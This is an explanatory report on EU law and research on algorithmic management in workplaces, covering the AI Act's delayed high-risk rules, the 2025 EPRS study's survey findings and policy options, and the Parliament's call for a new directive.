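The Commission published draft guidelines on these questions on 19 May 2026, according to *Draft commission guidelines on high risk AI implications for the workplace*, by the law firm Faegre Drinker. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* warns employers that adding a human reviewer does not by itself change a system's classification. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that the main test is whether the system materially influences the decision. This reading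 is sensible given the call-centre evidence, since a manager who sees a low score before looking at someone's work may not really be reviewing the score.

*Notice to workers.* Under *Article 26*, as published on the European Commission's website, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The article does not give them a right to refuse or negotiate. Under *Recital 92*, existing duties to inform or consult workers still apply, including those in a 2002 EU directive and in national law. The notice that the AI Act adds to workers' existing rights is far less than the co-determination Moore recommended.

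Article 5 of the AI Act forbids employers to use AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre, for example, may not use software to detect boredom or anger in an agent's voice. The Act lists emotion recognition that remains legal as high-risk. The Platform Work Directive goes further for platform workers, because its ban on processing data about emotional states is not limited to biometric data.

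### The postponement to December 2027

The high-risk duties for workplace AI were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In June 2026, the Parliament and the Council agreed to delay them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Shaping Tomorrow's *Europe Deferred Its Workplace-AI Rules to 2027* (2026) dates the Council's final approval to 29 June. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, left the main duties unchanged, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

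In its press release *AI Act* (European Parliament, 2026), the Parliament presented the package as helping companies while preserving the Act's main provisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and argues that the EU has only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. The delay also leaves workers without the Act's specific safeguards, including the duty to notify them, for another 16 months when employers use AI to rank applicants or staff.

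The delay does not affect the ban on inferring emotions, which has applied since February 2025. Other laws also continue to bind employers. *The Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide for employers by the law firm Cuatrecasas, cites the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions and national rules on disclosure. In Spain, employers must inform workers' legal representatives about the algorithms they use. Portuguese law requires employers to inform each affected employee as well as works councils and unions.

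## The 2025 study and the call for a law covering all workplaces

A warehouse employee whose targets come from a fixed formula can fall outside both the Platform Work Directive and the AI Act. In their 2025 study for EPRS, De Micheli and colleagues concluded that the EU should adopt a new directive on algorithmic management.

### Interviews and case studies

Researchers from the Italian research foundation Fondazione Giacomo Brodolini, the consultancy Milieu and the Belgian university KU Leuven wrote the study. They reviewed existing research, analysed survey data, and examined the laws of the EU and six member states.

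They also held five interviews to check their literature review. The interviewees represented CEC, a European confederation of managers; the union federation industriAll Europe; the IT services company Wipro; New York University; and the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups. None came from an employers' federation. All five broadly agreed with the review and wanted stronger regulation, but the agreement of five people is weak evidence about workplaces across Europe. Newer tools also came up in the interviews, such as devices that supposedly detect "micro-stress".

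The four case studies cover Italian logistics, French healthcare, German car manufacturing and Danish telecoms. The Italian and French studies rely mostly on a few earlier publications and describe whole sectors rather than particular workplaces. In Italian logistics, for example, software assigns efficient delivery routes but often doesn't account for breaks or the stress of city traffic.

The German case is more specific. At Audi's Neckarsulm plant, AI examines about 1.5 million spot welds per shift and flags suspicious ones, whereas staff previously checked samples with ultrasound. But this is a poor example of algorithmic management because the software doesn't evaluate workers.

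The Danish case has better evidence about workers. In one survey, 40% of Danish union representatives said that electronic monitoring or algorithmic management was harming their colleagues' work environment. But the researchers found no documentation of health effects in Danish telecoms, so they used a Nordic survey of call-centre and customer service workers instead.

### How common algorithmic management is

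De Micheli and colleagues compared four surveys from 2024 and found that they could not establish a single benchmark.

| Survey | Who answered | EU | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Working Conditions Survey | Workers | 42.3% | 38.1% |
| Eurobarometer | Workers | 51.3% | 47.5% |
| EU-OSHA's survey of enterprises | Firms | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| OECD employer survey | Firms | 79% in four countries | 78% |

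The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed firms in four EU countries (France, Germany, Italy and Spain). Its German figure is almost five times EU-OSHA's, although both count firms, probably mainly because the OECD asked a broader question. On monitoring, EU-OSHA asked whether a firm used "machines, systems or computers" to track performance. The OECD asked about software that partially or fully automates management, and counted any firm that used at least one of 15 types of tool.

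A firm with only shift-planning software could therefore count as a user in the OECD survey. Across the four countries, 69% of firms used software to give instructions or assign work, while only 6% used it to monitor the content or tone of conversations and emails. The OECD also left out the smallest firms, which use these tools less. But this cannot explain most of the difference, because EU-OSHA found a rate of only 28% even among large companies.

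Counting workers instead of firms also changes the result. Suppose a town has nine firms with 10 employees each and one firm with 910. If only the large firm uses algorithmic management, and only on half its staff, 10% of firms use it but it affects 45.5% of workers. This helps explain how 38.1% of German workers could report algorithmic management when only 16.5% of German firms did.

The two worker surveys also differ in what they cover. The Working Conditions Survey covers people's own work, while the Eurobarometer figure covers use in their workplace, so an accountant could answer yes to the Eurobarometer because of software in the warehouse. The surveys rank countries differently too. Denmark has the highest rate in the Working Conditions Survey, at 70.1%, but its 47% in the Eurobarometer is below the EU average.

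The 2025 study defines algorithmic management as the use of AI to automate managers' tasks, but the question in its main survey was about monitoring by "a computer programme". The 42.3% therefore includes people whose employers use ordinary software, so it is not the share of workers managed by AI.

Many people in secure jobs also reported algorithmic management. The rate was 69% in financial services, 56% in transport and 24% in agriculture. Permanent employees reported it more often than people without a permanent contract (44% against 35%), and workers with a union or safety representative reported it more often than those without (47% against 32%). The authors think the second difference reflects workplace size, since large, formal organisations are more likely to have both representatives and management software.

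### Effects on stress, autonomy and rest

De Micheli and colleagues used the Working Conditions Survey to compare workers who reported algorithmic management with workers in the same country, sector and occupation who did not. They adjusted for age, sex, education, migrant background, firm size, type of contract and part-time work.

| Outcome | Share of workers reporting it | Difference with algorithmic management, in percentage points |
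|---|---|---|
| Stress | 23.9% | +6.2 |
| Work is bad for their health | 26.9% | +4.8 |
| Able to take an hour off when needed | 67.7% | −6.3 |
| Good work-life balance | 84.1% | −2.4 |
| Sufficient rest between workdays | 82.6% | −2.3 |
| Autonomy at work | 49.6% | −2.0, not statistically significant |

These are associations, and because the survey questioned people at one point in time, it cannot show whether stress rose after an employer installed the software. Employers may be more likely to monitor jobs that already have tight deadlines, and the adjustments would remove only part of that difference. The authors acknowledge that causality is hard to establish. Even so, their summary lists autonomy among the things that would deteriorate as algorithmic management spreads, although they found no statistically significant effect on it.

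They also checked whether workers did better if their employer had a formal procedure for contesting the software's decisions. Where one existed, the disadvantage in taking an hour off disappeared, but the procedure made no clear difference to stress, rest or the other outcomes. On this evidence, a right to challenge decisions would not do much about stress, which may depend more on the targets themselves. The right may still be worth having for fairness.

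### The projected rise to 55.5%

Based on the modelling in their impact assessment, the authors expect the share of workers affected to rise from 42.3% to 55.5% in the medium term without new EU legislation. MLex's *Tighter rules on workplace AI needed, European Parliament study says* (2025) summarised this as over half of EU workers soon being affected. By the Eurobarometer's measure, more than half were already affected in 2024.

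The rise would put 13.2 more workers in every 100 under algorithmic management. If algorithmic management caused the whole 6.2-point difference in stress, about 0.8 more workers per 100 would be stressed, raising the share from 23.9% to roughly 24.7%. This fits the study's description of a slight increase. Some people are affected more than the average, but the case for a law is weak if it depends on this number alone.

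Adoption could also be slower than projected. In the OECD survey, firms that already used many of the tools were more likely to plan further use, but 79% of firms that used none cited high cost as a barrier. In France, Germany, Italy and Spain, staff resistance was these firms' second most important reason for not using the tools.

### The Commission's survey of 70,316 workers

The Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger survey on the same subject, AIM-WORK. It collected 70,316 responses from all member states in 2024 and 2025, according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*, a summary by the researchers. Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI* reports that algorithmic management affected about a quarter of workers, and that employers tracked the working hours of 37%. A quarter is well below 42.3%, which again suggests that the definition matters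 a lot. Desmarais (2025), in *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI*, gives a similar proportion, but of workplaces rather than workers.

Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) report the full results in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*. They use "platformisation" to mean the spread of digital monitoring and algorithmic management through ordinary workplaces. They found that some types of platformisation had no significant implications for working conditions. But conditions were generally worse for people whose work combined every form of monitoring and algorithmic management in the survey, and for people under the types most common in manual work.

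This result is more useful to lawmakers than the EPRS study's comparison of workers with and without algorithmic management. It suggests that a law should focus on intensive combinations of tools instead of treating a shift planner and constant surveillance alike. AIM-WORK also relies on workers' reports, so it does not show whether the software caused the worse conditions.

### Gaps in existing law

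De Micheli and colleagues found that EU law already provides a baseline of protection but lacks a coherent set of rules for the workplace. The table lists the main gaps they identified for people outside platform work.

| Subject | Existing EU law | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | General duties to inform and consult workers | No clear duty to disclose algorithmic management, and an exemption for small firms |
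| Prior assessment | Assessments of risks to data protection and fundamental rights | The duties apply to only some companies, and the AI Act's version leaves out most private employers |
| Working time | Rules on hours and rest | No explicit rules on software that sets shifts or pace |
| Discrimination | Bans on discrimination by sex, age, ethnicity and other grounds | No safeguard against algorithmic bias based on socioeconomic status or type of employment |
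| Health and safety | A duty to protect workers, including from psychosocial risks | No specific duties on algorithmic management |
| Enforcement | Separate authorities for data, products, labour and safety | Little coordination, and mostly individual remedies |

The GDPR also relies partly on individual consent, a weakness Moore pointed out in 2020. National definitions of "worker" differ, so the same EU labour law can protect different groups in different countries.

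People still have some protection in some of these gaps. For example, an employer whose software sets a dangerous pace may already be breaking general safety law, though a specific duty would be clearer and easier to enforce. But an employee in a firm too small for the consultation rules has no such general right to rely on.

### Three options

The study compared three ways of filling the gaps. The mildest was a non-binding Council recommendation. The study predicted that some governments would follow it with laws and others with voluntary measures, so protection would remain uneven, especially in small businesses.

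The EU could instead amend existing directives on health and safety, consultation, working time, working conditions and platform work. This could close most or all of the gaps. But companies that use no algorithmic management would also face uncertainty and costs from changes to long-standing laws, and member states were still transposing the Platform Work Directive.

The third option was a new directive. De Micheli and colleagues preferred it because it could cover the same gaps while affecting only employers that use algorithmic management. They also thought it would give companies the most legal certainty and would probably cost companies and public authorities less than amending several laws. Companies operating in several countries would benefit from common rules, since some member states had begun to legislate differently.

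Their preference rests mainly on a judgement about legal design, because the survey results could support either binding option. The advantage of a narrow law also depends on how it defines algorithmic management. If that definition covered every program that plans shifts or records hours, the new directive would reach most medium-sized and large companies.

### From the committee's draft to the resolution

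EMPL's rapporteur was Andrzej Buła, a Polish member of the centre-right European People's Party. The committee debated his draft on 15 July 2025. According to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*, the draft explicitly asked the Commission for a directive, and all the political groups supported legislation. They emphasised transparency, information for employees and human supervision of sensitive decisions.

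MLex reported on the finished study on 27 October and EMPL adopted its report on 11 November, so MEPs had 15 days to use the published text. The full Parliament adopted the resolution on 17 December by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions, according to the Parliament's legislative summary.

The European Parliament's resolution cites the study among the documents it is based on. The resolution labels it a "European Added Value Assessment" and the study's cover says "Cost of non-Europe", but the title, publisher and month match. The resolution also cites the OECD's employer survey and the European Commission's study of algorithmic management. The Commission's study covered developments only up to September 2023, so the EPRS team had more recent survey data.

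The request closely resembles the study's third option. The Parliament asked for a proposal specifically on algorithmic management, to fill gaps in existing law and give companies legal certainty. The study probably strengthened the argument for this request, but Buła's draft already called for a directive. Commission President von der Leyen had also asked Roxana Mînzatu for an initiative on algorithmic management when assigning her responsibility for jobs.

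### The dispute over a new law

Bitkom, which represents Germany's digital industry, urged MEPs to reject the committee's report before the December vote. The best argument against a new law is that employers already have to follow several. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* lists the GDPR, the directive on informing and consulting workers, and the safety directive that requires employers to assess psychosocial risks. The AI Act's duties for employers will not apply until December 2027, so nobody yet knows how much they will help. De Micheli and colleagues accept that a new directive would impose compliance costs.

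Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that none of these laws covers every tool conventional employers use. A system can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules.

Existing protection may also weaken. The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR in the Digital Omnibus. Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute concluded that these changes would reduce the data rights of all workers in the EU, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026). Uber drivers have used requests for their data to defend their rights at work. If such requests become harder to make, the argument that workers can rely on the GDPR becomes less convincing.

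Aloisi and De Stefano want the new law to require risk assessments and independent human review, ban intrusive surveillance, and hold employers responsible for software they buy. They also want unions to negotiate over whether and how employers introduce a system, because workers have no real influence if they hear about it shortly before it is installed. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting the workers improved job quality and kept the productivity gains.

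Three firms in a country with strong works councils are limited evidence for an EU-wide rule. Opponents could also point to Denmark, where unions and employers included algorithmic management in the 2023 bargaining round without an EU law requiring it. But bargaining works only where workers have someone to negotiate for them. In the Working Conditions Survey, 32% of workers without a union or safety representative reported algorithmic management. These workers would gain most from legal rights that do not depend on bargaining, such as limits on surveillance.

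### The Quality Jobs Act

The Commission plans to include algorithmic management in the Quality Jobs Act, a broader law on working conditions. In March 2026 the EESC (2026) adopted an opinion with a roadmap for AI and algorithmic management at work. The Commission opened the second stage of its consultation with unions and employers in July. By August, money.ro's *UE pregătește noi reguli pentru piața muncii* (2026) described AI and algorithms in staff management as one of the law's most important chapters, alongside plans on telework and the right to disconnect.

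In a broad law, rules on algorithmic management have to compete with other demands. When 800 workers rallied outside the Commission's headquarters on 1 December, their main concerns were subcontracting, labour intermediaries and inspections, according to the construction union federation EFBWW. In Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026), Susanna Salovaara, who heads the Brussels office of two Finnish union confederations, spoke of fears that the political climate would lead the EU to weaken its rules on AI at work.

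Mînzatu had hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December. On 7 December, Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) gave the planned publication date as 15 December and reported that unions were asking the Commission to rework the text. Once the Commission publishes the proposal, the Parliament and the Council can begin amending it.
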